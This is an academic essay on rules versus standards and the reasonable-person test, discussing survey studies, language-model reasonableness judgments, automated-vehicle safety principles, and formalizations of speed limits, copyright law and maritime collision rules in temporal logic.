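In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court decides the content of a standard afterwards, for example when it judges whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter. A rule can also be complicated, like the speed limit on French motorways, which drops when it rains.

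Rules usually cost more to make than standards, because somebody has to study the roads and choose the numbers, but standards cost more to apply, because every driver has to work out what is reasonable and a court may have to do it again after an accident. Rules are therefore cheaper overall where the same situation comes up often. Suppose a study of one road costs £10,000, and judging a reasonable speed costs each driver 5p more in time and effort than reading a sign. Leaving out the courts, the rule becomes cheaper after 200,000 trips, which takes 20 days on a street with 10,000 cars a day and about 55 years on a farm track with ten. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

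Most household instructions are like the farm track, since the commander gives them once, for one situation, such as a particular shelf. But a company that makes robots can use the same rule in a million of them at almost no extra cost, so even a very detailed rule may be worth writing if somebody can foresee the circumstances. A designer who replaces "reasonable speed" with a table of speeds for fog, ice and school hours no longer has a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the content is fixed before the car sets off.

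### No vehicles in the park

Rules also have unclear cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example in 1958 of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that general words have a settled core of meaning and an unsettled edge, a feature he later called open texture.

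In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart traced the uncertainty at the edges of legal rules to two causes. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their own aims are partly unsettled until an unexpected case arises. People who ban vehicles from a park to keep it quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. In that case, asking what they intended would not help, because they had no intention about toy cars. Somebody has to make a new decision, and theories of legal interpretation differ on how.

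The formula G ¬(vehicle ∧ in_park) also leaves open what counts as a "vehicle", so whether it bars a six-wheeled delivery robot from the park depends on how a programmer happened to label the robot.

Standards have clear cases too. Anyone would call it unreasonable to drive past a school at 100 km/h while the children are leaving. The two speed laws differ in degree, since "reasonable" has many borderline cases and the number 50 has almost none.

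### Guiding someone who can think

Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that a "reasonable speed" statute from an Ohio case of 1917 guides drivers by making them use their own practical reasoning. He is answering the objection that people cannot follow a vague law because it doesn't tell them what to do. Under the statute, a driver has to look at the road and work out what kind of driving suits it, which takes more thought than comparing the speedometer with a posted limit. Waldron thinks that this respects people's dignity and capacity for agency as much as a rule does, in a different way.

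Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, also warns that police officers and judges may later apply the standard differently than the driver did. Words like "reasonable" work best where there is good reason to expect drivers and officials to agree.

A standard relies on whoever follows it to use practical reasoning, which a machine that only checks formulas cannot do. In G reasonable_speed, as in G ¬mess, something outside the formula has to determine whether the atom is true. If a designer supplies thresholds, the designer has done the reasoning and the car follows a rule. If a program judges from the road ahead whether the speed is reasonable, the machine may be doing something like what Waldron describes, but the formula contributes nothing to that judgment.

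There is a famous candidate for such a program. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if he omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, uses an example that suits the shelf-painter. Mike is painting his house and leaves a tin of lead paint open by the garage, where the neighbour's dog eats some. Suppose that putting the lid on would have cost Mike 50 cents' worth of time, the vet charges $1,000, and the chance of a dog finding the tin was one in 500. Then P × L is $2 and Mike was negligent. If dogs rarely come by and the chance was one in 5,000, P × L is 20 cents and he was not. A machine can easily do this arithmetic, but someone has to supply the three numbers, and L has to include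 a price for the dog's suffering.

Most people seem to judge carelessness far more by what others do than by costs and benefits. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read about accidents and rated how negligent someone had been in omitting a precaution. Ratings were about 5 points higher on a 21-point scale when 90% of people normally took the precaution than when 10% did. They were only 1.1 points higher when the precaution was cheap enough to be worth its cost, a difference that may have been due to chance. Judges have often given less weight to common practice. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1903 that it may be evidence of what people ought to do but does not settle it.

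### The average, the ideal or a mixture

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a reasonable person is an average one or an ideal one. Taking the average literally leads to absurd results. US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer remarked that nobody expects a court to treat a 17-year-old suspect as a married 35-year-old woman with a job. Average people also speed and drive when tired. But an ideal person would take every worthwhile precaution, which is more than courts usually demand.

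Tobia ran three experiments to find out how ordinary people use the word. In the first, 48 people gave a reasonable figure for each of 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day or lies told a week. Tobia compared their answers with the averages and ideals that other people had given in an earlier study of what counts as normal. In the second, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were on a jury. The third used 13 quantities closer to real disputes and divided 217 people into four groups, which estimated the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amount. These are some of the mean answers:

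| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Days to accept a contract | 14.7 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 12.8% | 22.2% | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| Times a person cleans the home in a month | 5.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

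The reasonable amount usually fell between the average and the ideal. Tobia counted 17 of the 20 quantities in the first experiment (the means he prints support 16), 18 of 20 in the second, and 11 of 13 in the third, both with and without the legal setting. He took one third as the chance rate. The exceptions include cleaning the home, where the reasonable figure was below both the average and the ideal, and the legally reasonable figure was above both.

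Tobia also tested how well the average and the ideal together predicted the reasonable amount. In nearly every comparison the pair did much better than either alone, although in the third experiment, without the legal setting, the ideal did almost as well by itself. With the legal setting, the weights on a logarithmic scale were 0.36 for the average and 0.65 for the ideal. Leaving out the constant term, this gives a rough formula:

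legally reasonable amount ≈ average^0.36 × ideal^0.65

For the wait before a trial, the formula gives 9.8 weeks, and the participants' mean was 9.6.

These results do not show that each person has a mixed idea of reasonableness. Different people supplied the averages, the ideals and the reasonable amounts, so the experiments compare only group means. If half the participants took "reasonable" to mean average and the other half took it to mean ideal, the mean would fall in between. Tobia considers another explanation, that people average several competing ideals, and replies that the answers would then fall on either side of the ideal equally often, whereas they fell mostly on the side of the average. A group divided between the two readings would also produce that pattern.

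Some of the mean answers would also make poor instructions for a machine. Participants put the reasonable amount for a person to cheat on taxes at $336, between $605 for the average amount and $136 for the ideal amount, and a machine that treated $336 as permitted would commit tax fraud.

Later studies have not overturned the main result. Tobia (2026) reviews the evidence in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and concludes that it counts against treating reasonableness as either an intuitive weighing of costs and benefits or a demanding moral test. The evidence favours an intermediate standard that draws on both what people do and what they should do.

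### A community in place of the commander

Tobia's pattern suggests a way to fill an open parameter without asking the commander. Suppose a survey finds that people take 30 hours on average to paint a shelf after promising to, and that they consider six hours ideal. The rough formula gives about 11 hours, so "within a reasonable time" becomes F[0,11] painted. In the earlier extensions, the curve, exceptions, ranking and weights often depended on what the particular commander wanted. Here, both numbers describe a community, and anybody can collect them.

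People can also apply a reasonableness standard to cases that no one has listed. Someone who has never thought about parrots can still say that a reasonable helper would rescue the neighbour's parrot. Of the methods discussed so far, this is the most promising for a machine that has to act without knowing its commander's intent.

The machine instead needs a model of what people usually do and what they approve of. The survey covers only ordinary circumstances. If the paint shop is closed, people take longer and nobody blames them, so the average and the ideal both change. The robot therefore needs a new pair of numbers for each situation. A table of survey answers might be acceptable in a behaviorist genie, since it doesn't describe anyone's mind in detail, but it wouldn't cover the parrot case. A program that could predict whether people would approve in a new case would have to know a great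 deal about people.

Someone also has to choose which community the reasonable person belongs to. Professional decorators would finish the shelf sooner than amateurs and leave fewer drips. *How to make a reasonable person*, an experimental study, found that participants imagined a reasonable person by starting with the defendant and keeping his normal attributes. It is unclear how this would apply to a robot that never gets tired but cannot smell gas. The robot could be compared with a careful person, a careful person with the robot's senses, or a well-made robot.

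The method fits negligence law better than private instructions. Negligence law protects people from strangers, so a driver cannot excuse himself by saying that his passenger likes speed. But the shelf and the tiles belong to the commander, who may want more or less than reasonable care, depending on his plans for the flat. The community's view is a sensible guess at what a commander wants when he has said nothing else, but it will be wrong if his wishes are unusual.

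### The careful and competent driver

Britain is trying to apply such a standard to machines. Its Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. A consultation on ten draft principles opened on 17 June 2026 and, according to the law firm CMS, closed on 9 September.

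The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) places the careful and competent driver above the average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also describes expecting no collisions at all as unrealistic. The standard is therefore somewhere between the average and the ideal, much like the answers in Tobia's experiments.

The government has found it hard to say more precisely where the standard lies. A call for evidence in 2025 produced no clear definition, and most respondents listed behaviours such as smooth braking and anticipating hazards. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public opinion for the department, also note that there is no clear definition. People in their workshops more readily described good driving by what the driver does than by accident figures.

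The draft principles follow this approach and describe behaviour, partly through further standards. One calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" in response to hazards, but "contextually appropriate" would hardly help an engineer who did not know what "careful" required.

Some respondents proposed a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected this for now because there are too few self-driving vehicles in Britain to produce statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and collision figures become available only after the minister must decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

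The last draft principle comes closest to a procedure. If developers use data about human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. Tobia calls this a corrected average, meaning what people actually do, adjusted for what they ought to do. Here the adjustment is to leave out bad drivers, so somebody has to decide who counts as distracted and whether a driver who exceeds the speed limit by 2 km/h follows the rules.

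The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane keeping. It would define a careful and competent driver as one who is as proficient as someone who qualifies to begin training as a driving examiner. This definition at least refers to real people, so engineers could record how they drive and compare it with how a car drives.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the standard is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. Courts apply it to driving after it has happened, but under the new Act the minister has to judge in advance whether a vehicle can drive safely, and then assess the whole fleet every year. Officials and engineers do the practical reasoning that Waldron values, and the car receives only the resulting software.

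### Language models as reasonable people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may already contain a rough model of what people do and approve of. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) compares the experience a judge uses to decide what is reasonable with training data, though it calls the analogy crude.

Arbel tested the idea by repeating three published experiments with language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's answers might reflect memorized negligence law or cues about which answer the researcher wanted. To guard against this, Arbel presented each scenario in a new session, with no memory of the others, and measured how the answers changed when one detail changed. In some sessions, Arbel had the model answer as a person with a given age, education, income and political leaning.

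In the negligence experiment, all the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to common practice than to cost, as people did. But both factors affected the models' ratings more than they affected people's. When the models played a person, common practice moved their ratings by 9.7 points, compared with 5 for people, and cost moved them by 4.4 points, compared with 1.1.

Another experiment concerned a customer who buys an item mainly to earn reward points. In one version, the shop assistant lies about the item, which is a camera and not a bicycle. In the other, he lies about the points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more in that case. Legal doctrine implies the opposite, since a lie that matters more should do more to undermine consent. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern as people, which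 is good evidence that they were not just reciting the law. In both versions, though, they rated consent far lower than people did.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter than how much it matters. That strength would help a robot recognise that a parcel or a drip is relevant, which a rulebook with no rule about parcels cannot do. It would help less with deciding how much weight to give a drip, and that weight determines whether the robot lays newspaper.

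Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared the sizes directly. They put 25 questions, including Tobia's 13, to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, with 20 attempts each. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and half ideal ones. The researchers judge that the models did fairly well overall and that no typical answer was wildly different from people's. That is generous for some questions, as the medians show:

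| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

On all four questions, the models' answers were more favourable to the government or companies than people's answers were. Across the whole survey, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other participants. A robot that relied on such a model would follow the judgement of a particular part of the community.

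The models' answers were also too similar to one another. On 20 of the 25 questions, the spread of their answers differed significantly from the spread of people's, and it was usually narrower. Almost all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. But the models may have been reproducing an actual rule, since California law presumes 24 hours to be reasonable notice.

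A robot has to choose one action, so a single typical answer is not always a drawback. But a model that gives the same answer every time hides how much people disagree, which would help the robot decide whether to ask the commander. If nearly everyone thinks a reasonable helper would stop for the parrot, the robot can stop without asking. If half think she would sign for the parcel and half think she would go on painting, it should ask.

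Even a single model can be inconsistent when the wording changes. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested how models apply legal terms to particular facts, a task closely related to judging reasonableness but distinct from it. Slight changes to a question's format sometimes reversed the conclusion, and the models' answers correlated at most moderately with people's. The researchers warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could exploit this by choosing the format. An engineer could also affect the outcome unknowingly. Asking a household robot's model "Would a reasonable helper stop to sign for the parcel?" instead of "Would a reasonable helper keep painting?" may decide whether the parcel goes back to the depot.

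## What happens when different people formalize the same rule

Engineers who turn a rule into code by hand can also change the outcome without noticing, even when the rule is as exact as a speed limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti had 52 programmers automate the enforcement of speed limits. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, a sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that compared the readings with the speed limits, counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

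### Speeding tickets

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to follow the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, which the researchers also explained aloud.

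Practical Ethics reports that the students' programs, all given the same data, issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Some students, especially in the group that followed the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

A few coding choices can produce this range. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and 600 of the 3,600 readings are above the limit. These readings fall into 12 stretches of speeding. In two of the stretches, the car is more than 5 mph over the limit at some point, but it is never more than 10 mph over.

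| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 600 |
| One for each stretch above the limit | 12 |
| One for each stretch more than 5 mph above | 2 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 mph above | 0 |

The programs that issue 600 and 12 tickets agree on which readings break the law, so the natural STL formula for a speed limit, G(speed ≤ limit), can't distinguish them. A single violation makes the formula false for the whole drive, and the formula doesn't specify how to count offences. Counting by stretches also requires a rule for brief slowdowns, because otherwise a driver who slows to the limit for one second halfway through a stretch would get two tickets instead of one.

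A programmer told to follow the intent of the law has to choose how much speeding to tolerate. American police officers usually tolerate 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to Ars Technica. In this example, a 5 mph tolerance would produce two tickets and a 10 mph tolerance would produce none.

An officer can decide at the roadside whether to let a particular driver off. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone has to make all such decisions in advance for a program. Many red-light cameras, for example, have a built-in grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes.

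When the researchers asked the students whether they would like to drive on roads policed by their own programs, the students said no. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one student who would have agreed if she could build in a secret exception for herself. The students' refusal is weak evidence that they thought they had misread the law, because even a perfect program would catch them every time they drove slightly over the speed limit.

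The researchers recommended that a legislature or police force draft a software specification and test the programs rigorously. They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because small details of the code require decisions by someone with the authority to make rules. A police force would probably notice during testing if a program issued 600 tickets for one commute. Most of the students had no specification, so the full range of their results is a poor guide to how much programs written from the same specification would differ.

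### Three encodings of a copyright statute

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested whether legal training and a shared method lead people to encode the same law more similarly. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on translating laws into code, encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. They used a programming language for defeasible deontic logic, the logic used for the Queensland overtaking rules.

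In the first week, the three coders separately encoded four sections on fair dealing, which allow people to use copyright works for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They could not talk to one another. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on a list of atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours each week for coding.

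To measure agreement, a program counted the atoms that two coders had in common and divided by the average number of atoms they had written. If one coder wrote 60 atoms, another wrote 40, and ten were the same, their similarity was 20%. The program compared rules in the same way. These are the averages for the three pairs of coders:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
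| Atoms after clean-up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules after clean-up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The clean-up was mostly clerical. The researchers made capitalization consistent, removed words such as "the", put atoms into the present tense and fixed rules that would not run. This raised the similarity of the first week's atoms from 4.3% to 39.6%, so much of the original disagreement was about spelling and style rather than law.

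The coders predictably shared more atoms after the meeting, because they could copy them from the same list. The rules are a better test, because the coders still had to write those alone. Before the clean-up, only one pair had any rules in common in the second week, and their score of 3% represents a single shared rule. After the clean-up, the second week's average was more than twice the first week's. The coders were working on different sections by then, so the meeting may not account for the whole improvement, and with only three coders the exact figures could easily have been different.

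Some of the remaining differences were in the level of detail. For the section on research and study, one coder used a single atom for the purpose of "research or study". Another wrote eight atoms that separated research from study and recorded, for example, whether a person had produced the work while lecturing or while teaching. Witt and colleagues recommend starting with fine detail, because a coder can later add a rule that combines the eight atoms into one.

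Other differences look like matters of style but affect the result. One provision gives the owner of copyright in a literary, musical or dramatic work, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it. With shortened names, one coder wrote

work, copyright, ¬computer_program ⇒ exclusive_right

and another wrote

- r: work, copyright ⇒ exclusive_right
- e: computer_program ⇒ ¬exclusive_right
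- e > r

Witt and colleagues accept both versions as technically sound and find the single rule more straightforward. But the versions give different results when nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program. In this logic, a rule applies only if all its conditions can be established, so the single rule gives the owner no right. In the other version, r applies and e does not, so the owner has the right until somebody shows that the work is a computer program. The two coders chose opposite defaults for missing information, probably without meaning to.

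The similarity score can be too low or too high. Two rules count as different even if they always give the same answer, as when one coder writes "if A or B, then C" and another splits it into two rules. Two atoms with the same name count as the same, although the coders may disagree about when the atom is true. Fair dealing is a standard, so three coders could all use an atom called fair_dealing while each had a different idea of what is fair. The project's convention was to mark such atoms with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them.

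Coders can also agree on an encoding that is wrong. Witt and colleagues cite the robodebt system, which the Australian government used to recover welfare payments. Legal errors in the system led to hundreds of thousands of false debts and a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Several coders who misread the law in the same way would have produced the same debts.

The coders had to work from the statute alone, without court decisions that might have settled some of their disagreements. Witt and colleagues think that lawyers and programmers working together can resolve many such difficulties by consulting definitions and past cases, except for uncertainty about the facts, which nobody can remove in advance. Their results are encouraging for anyone who wants a common encoding, because two hours of discussion and some tidying brought the coders much closer to one.

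### Numbers for ships

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS) contain much vaguer language than a speed limit. Rule 8 requires a ship to act "in ample time" and with due regard to "good seamanship". Rule 16 requires a ship that must give way to take "early and substantial action". *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2021) translates some of these regulations into metric temporal logic, which has atomic propositions, as LTL does, and time intervals, as STL does.

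Their rule for crossing ships applies when another ship approaches from the right, the two are on a collision course, and the situation lasts for at least a minute. With the numbers filled in, it is roughly

G( crossing_persists → (F[0,120] large_right_turn ∧ F[60,180] ¬crossing) )

The ship must have made a large turn to the right within 120 seconds of the start of the encounter, and the crossing situation must be over at some moment between 60 and 180 seconds. These are the main numbers behind the formulas:

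| What the formula has to define | Number chosen |
|---|---|
| Ships on a collision course, so that one or both must act | collision possible within 420 seconds |
| Time to decide that the situation will last | 60 seconds |
| Time for each stage of the manoeuvre | 60 seconds |
| A turn large enough for the other ship to notice | 20 degrees |
| Keeping one's course | a change of less than 10 degrees |
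| Meeting head-on | within 5 degrees |
| A safe distance | no collision possible within 300 seconds |
| A safe speed | 0 to 20 metres per second |

The regulations fix the angle that separates overtaking from crossing. For the numbers in the table, Krasowski and Althoff cite the regulations and "expert knowledge", but they name no experts and report no survey. They present the numbers as settings users can change. With their settings, two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots have to take each other into account when they are about 2.5 nautical miles apart. They acknowledge that this may be too cautious near the shore.

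The speed limit in Krasowski and Althoff's formalization has almost no effect. The regulations make a safe speed depend on visibility, traffic and the ship's equipment. Krasowski and Althoff assume good visibility and little traffic, and set the maximum at 20 metres per second (about 39 knots), a typical limit of ships' engines. Any forward speed that such a ship can reach therefore counts as safe. Their later paper drops the rule because the model of the ship already guarantees compliance.

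The choice of a five-degree limit for head-on meetings matters much more. Krasowski and Althoff note that the regulations give no figure and that other researchers usually choose five or ten degrees. Suppose two ships of equal speed are on a collision course, and ship A sees ship B four degrees to the right of its bow. B's course is then eight degrees off the exact opposite of A's. With a limit of ten degrees, this is a head-on meeting, and both ships must turn right.

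With a limit of five degrees, the encounter is not a head-on meeting, because the courses are not close enough to opposite. It is not a crossing either, because B is less than five degrees from A's bow and so counts as in front rather than to the right. None of the formulas for encounters requires either ship to turn. The ships eventually break the rule about safe distance, but that rule does not specify a manoeuvre. In the regulations, rule 14 covers such cases by requiring a crew in any doubt about whether a meeting is head-on to assume that it is, but nothing in the formulas represents doubt.

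A formula can also differ from the explanation published with it. Krasowski and Athoff explain that a collision is possible if the ships could meet in less than the chosen time. But their printed formula is true when the ships' relative speed is at most the distance between them divided by that time, which means they need at least that long to meet. For the two ships at 15 knots, it would be true only while they were more than about 2.5 nautical miles apart, so the collision warning would stop as they came closer. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper's worked example follows the explanation.

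Krasowski and Althoff tested the rules on the recorded tracks of about 1,300 ships off the US coast, and 98% of the ships obeyed every rule. That is reassuring, because formulas that most crews constantly broke would be hard to defend as a reading of the regulations. But Krasowski and Althoff expected high compliance because ships on the open sea have plenty of room, and a ship that never comes onto a collision course satisfies all the formulas about giving way, whatever numbers they contain. The result would be stronger evidence for the 20 degrees or the 120 seconds if it covered only ships that had to give way.

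### What the ship formulas leave out

The 2021 paper covers only one paragraph of rule 8, about passing at a safe distance, so it omits the paragraph that contains "in ample time" and "good seamanship". The times in its formulas still determine what counts as early enough, but the formulas don't represent seamanship. The paper also leaves out shallow water, marked channels, poor visibility and ships without engines.

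It omits the last-minute manoeuvre as well, which a ship must make if the other one fails to give way. According to the paper, this depends too much on traffic, obstacles and weather, and the regulations do not describe it precisely enough to formalize. Three years later, the same researchers added it, in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024):

G( emergency → (emergency_manoeuvre U emergency_resolved) )

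The difficulty is now in the atom emergency_manoeuvre. The ship is supposed to minimize the risk of collision, but the regulations do not define what that means, and Krasowski and Althoff say they can neither specify it formally nor verify it. Instead they programmed three responses. Depending on where the other ship is, their ship turns by 90 degrees, speeds up, or steers behind the other ship's stern. In their tests the ship always complied with the formalized rules and never collided, but a navigator might have chosen a less risky response.

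The two researchers also improved their own formula for the rule on crossing ships, although the regulation had not changed. In the 2021 version, the give-way ship had to end the crossing situation, which it could do by turning until the other ship was almost straight ahead, even if they were still on a collision course. The 2024 version requires that a collision no longer be possible.

Encounters between three or more ships remain unsolved. A ship has to hold its course while another overtakes it, but it has to give way to a third that crosses from its right. The regulations do not rank these duties, so the 2024 paper considers only two ships at a time and calls for regulators to settle the matter before autonomous ships enter commercial service. Human crews already have to rely on their seamanship in such situations.

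*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) takes its traffic rules, including some of the angles, from the two papers. Programs that copy the same numbers will agree, but their agreement adds no evidence that the numbers are right. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of monitoring ships in real time, cites five works that formalize the rules in temporal logic, so ships from different makers might not follow the same version.

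Suppose B is now seven degrees to the right of A's bow, and the ships are again moving at equal speed on a collision course. A's maker has set the head-on limit to ten degrees and B's maker has set it to five. Under the 2021 definitions, B's program classifies the encounter as a crossing in which A must give way, so B holds its course. A's program classifies it as neither a crossing nor head-on, so A has no duty to turn. If both makers had chosen five degrees, A would have given way, but if both had chosen ten, neither ship would have had a duty to turn, even though their programs agreed.

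## Whether any of these extensions works without the commander's intent

Two ships whose programs both use a ten-degree limit can agree about their duties and still be heading for a collision. Anyone can see that something has gone wrong, because the regulations exist to prevent collisions. The purpose of "don't make a mess" is harder to work out from the words, and a commander who accepts flour on the worktop but not on the carpet may never have explained why. It is tempting to conclude that a machine can obey him only if it understands his intent. That conclusion runs together three claims:

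- The commander's intent determines what his instruction means.
- The right value of an open parameter depends on the commander's intent.
- The machine has to estimate the commander's intent while it acts.

Even if the claims about meaning and parameters are true, the claim about estimating can be false. The right temperature for a living room depends on what the people in it want, and on some theories the meaning of "turn it up to nineteen" depends on what the speaker has in mind. But a thermostat only compares two temperatures. Its owner expressed his intent by setting the dial, and the thermostat needs no information about him afterwards. Similarly, an engineer could ask the commander on Monday how long he would wait for his shelf if the paint shop were open, closed or out of white, and write the answers in a table. On Friday the robot would only have to read the clock and the table.

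The argument would be complete if the right action sometimes depended on what the commander wants, when nobody has recorded it and the machine has no other way to find out. McCarthy's rowboat and Searle's steak examples give reason to expect such cases, but they don't show how often such cases arise or how much harm a wrong guess would do.

The claim about parameters is only partly true. How many minutes are worth spending on a clean tile depends on the commander's plans for the flat, but how long a pilot can fly with a failing gearbox depends mostly on the gearbox. Where strangers bear the risk, as on a road, the commander's wishes may hardly matter.

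### Texts and their authors

The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash defend a strong version of the claim about meaning. They argue that nobody can interpret a text without referring, at least implicitly, to what its author meant, because marks are a text only if somebody meant something by them.

Suppose the helper finds a tin in the cupboard labelled GIFT. The tin is a present if an English speaker wrote the label, but it contains poison if a German speaker did. The shapes of the letters do not settle which language the word belongs to. Alexander and Prakash allow that a person can take over somebody else's marks and mean something new by them, or imagine what they would mean if another author had written them, but both cases still involve an author. *This Is Not a Sentence*, a law review article, similarly holds that "sentence meaning" exists only in theory, and that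 a text's meaning comes from the intention behind a particular utterance.

Textualists, who want judges to keep to the words of a statute, appear to deny all this. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the law governs, not the intent of the lawgiver. The philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong treats this as an extreme position but notes, following Alexander and Prakash, that Scalia let courts correct scrivener's errors, which are slips in writing a text down. If the commander leaves a note that says "paint the self", the helper reads it as "shelf". It is natural to say that she has corrected a slip because she knows what he meant to write.

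The textualist can reply that the words mean what a reasonable reader would take them to mean. Such a reader would also see that "self" is a slip, and she would leave the tin alone in a house in Munich. She needs to know the setting and how people write, but she needs no special access to the writer's mind. Alexander and Prakash would say that she is still looking for an intention, that of a hypothetical author. They think the real dispute is whether to look for the intent of the actual author or a hypothetical one, and which evidence of intent a judge should consider.

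The two sides now disagree less about what meaning is than about what interpreters should do. The difference still matters for a machine, because an engineer can work out much of a hypothetical author's intent in advance from dictionaries and customs.

The textualist's reasons apply better to statutes than to household instructions. Members of a legislature may have voted for the same words with different aims, and citizens need to learn their duties from the published text. A household instruction usually has one author, who may be close enough to ask. If he says "shelf" when he means the bookcase, and the helper realises this but paints the shelf anyway, it doesn't help the author that a reasonable reader would have done the same.

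Alexander and Prakash also explain that a text's authoritative meaning can differ from what its author meant when the rules bar the official interpreter from considering some of the evidence. A formal command language imposes a very strict rule of this kind, since a controller built for G ¬mess can use only the formula, the labelling function and its sensors. So even if their theory of meaning is correct, a machine can follow the authoritative meaning of a formula without any model of its author, though that meaning may not be what the author wanted.

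### Grice and Wittgenstein

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the intention-based view of meaning its best-known form in 1957. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce an effect in the hearer through the hearer's recognition of that intention. The commander means that the helper should paint the shelf if he intends his words to get her to paint it partly because she sees that he wants her to. If he only leaves a brush and an open tin of paint where she will find them, hoping she will think of painting by herself, he has not told her to paint the shelf, even if she does.

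By this standard, someone who types G ¬mess into a synthesis program tells the controller nothing, because he can't expect it to recognise his intention. He is much more like the man turning the thermostat dial. If he communicates with anyone, it is with the engineer who defined the atoms.

Grice's account describes what speakers intend but leaves open how much hearers have to work out. According to *Rules, Acts and Interpretation* (2011), an essay on communication influenced by Wittgenstein, Recanati holds that all understanding involves interpreting words in context but that normal communication needs no inference about the speaker's intentions. A helper who hears "put the kettle on" fills the kettle and switches it on without first inferring what the speaker intends, though she may need to if he says "it's getting late" and looks at the unpainted shelf. If Recanati is right, the claim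 about estimating intent is also false of much human obedience.

Galen Strawson (2018) also challenges Grice. He describes a community, the As, who think in eighteenth-century English but have no intentions to communicate and no concept of such an intention. He maintains that they still have a language. Strawson calls the paper more a story than an argument, and a reader who shares Grice's view could deny that the As' sounds are a language.

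Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains an order that someone might give a household robot. A speaker tells another person to show the children a game. That person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and excluded them when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, and his complaint is still fair.

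A commander's intent can cover cases he never thought about, because other things he cares about settle them. John had not thought about coffee beans, but his offer of tea makes it fairly clear what he would want. Intent can also leave a case undecided, as it did for the toy cars in Hart's park.

Wittgenstein's better-known example is a pupil who learns to count in twos. He does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. Repeating the rule does not help, because he believes he is already following it, and he can misunderstand any explanation in a new way. For Wittgenstein, people follow rules through training and shared custom, without having to interpret the rule each time.

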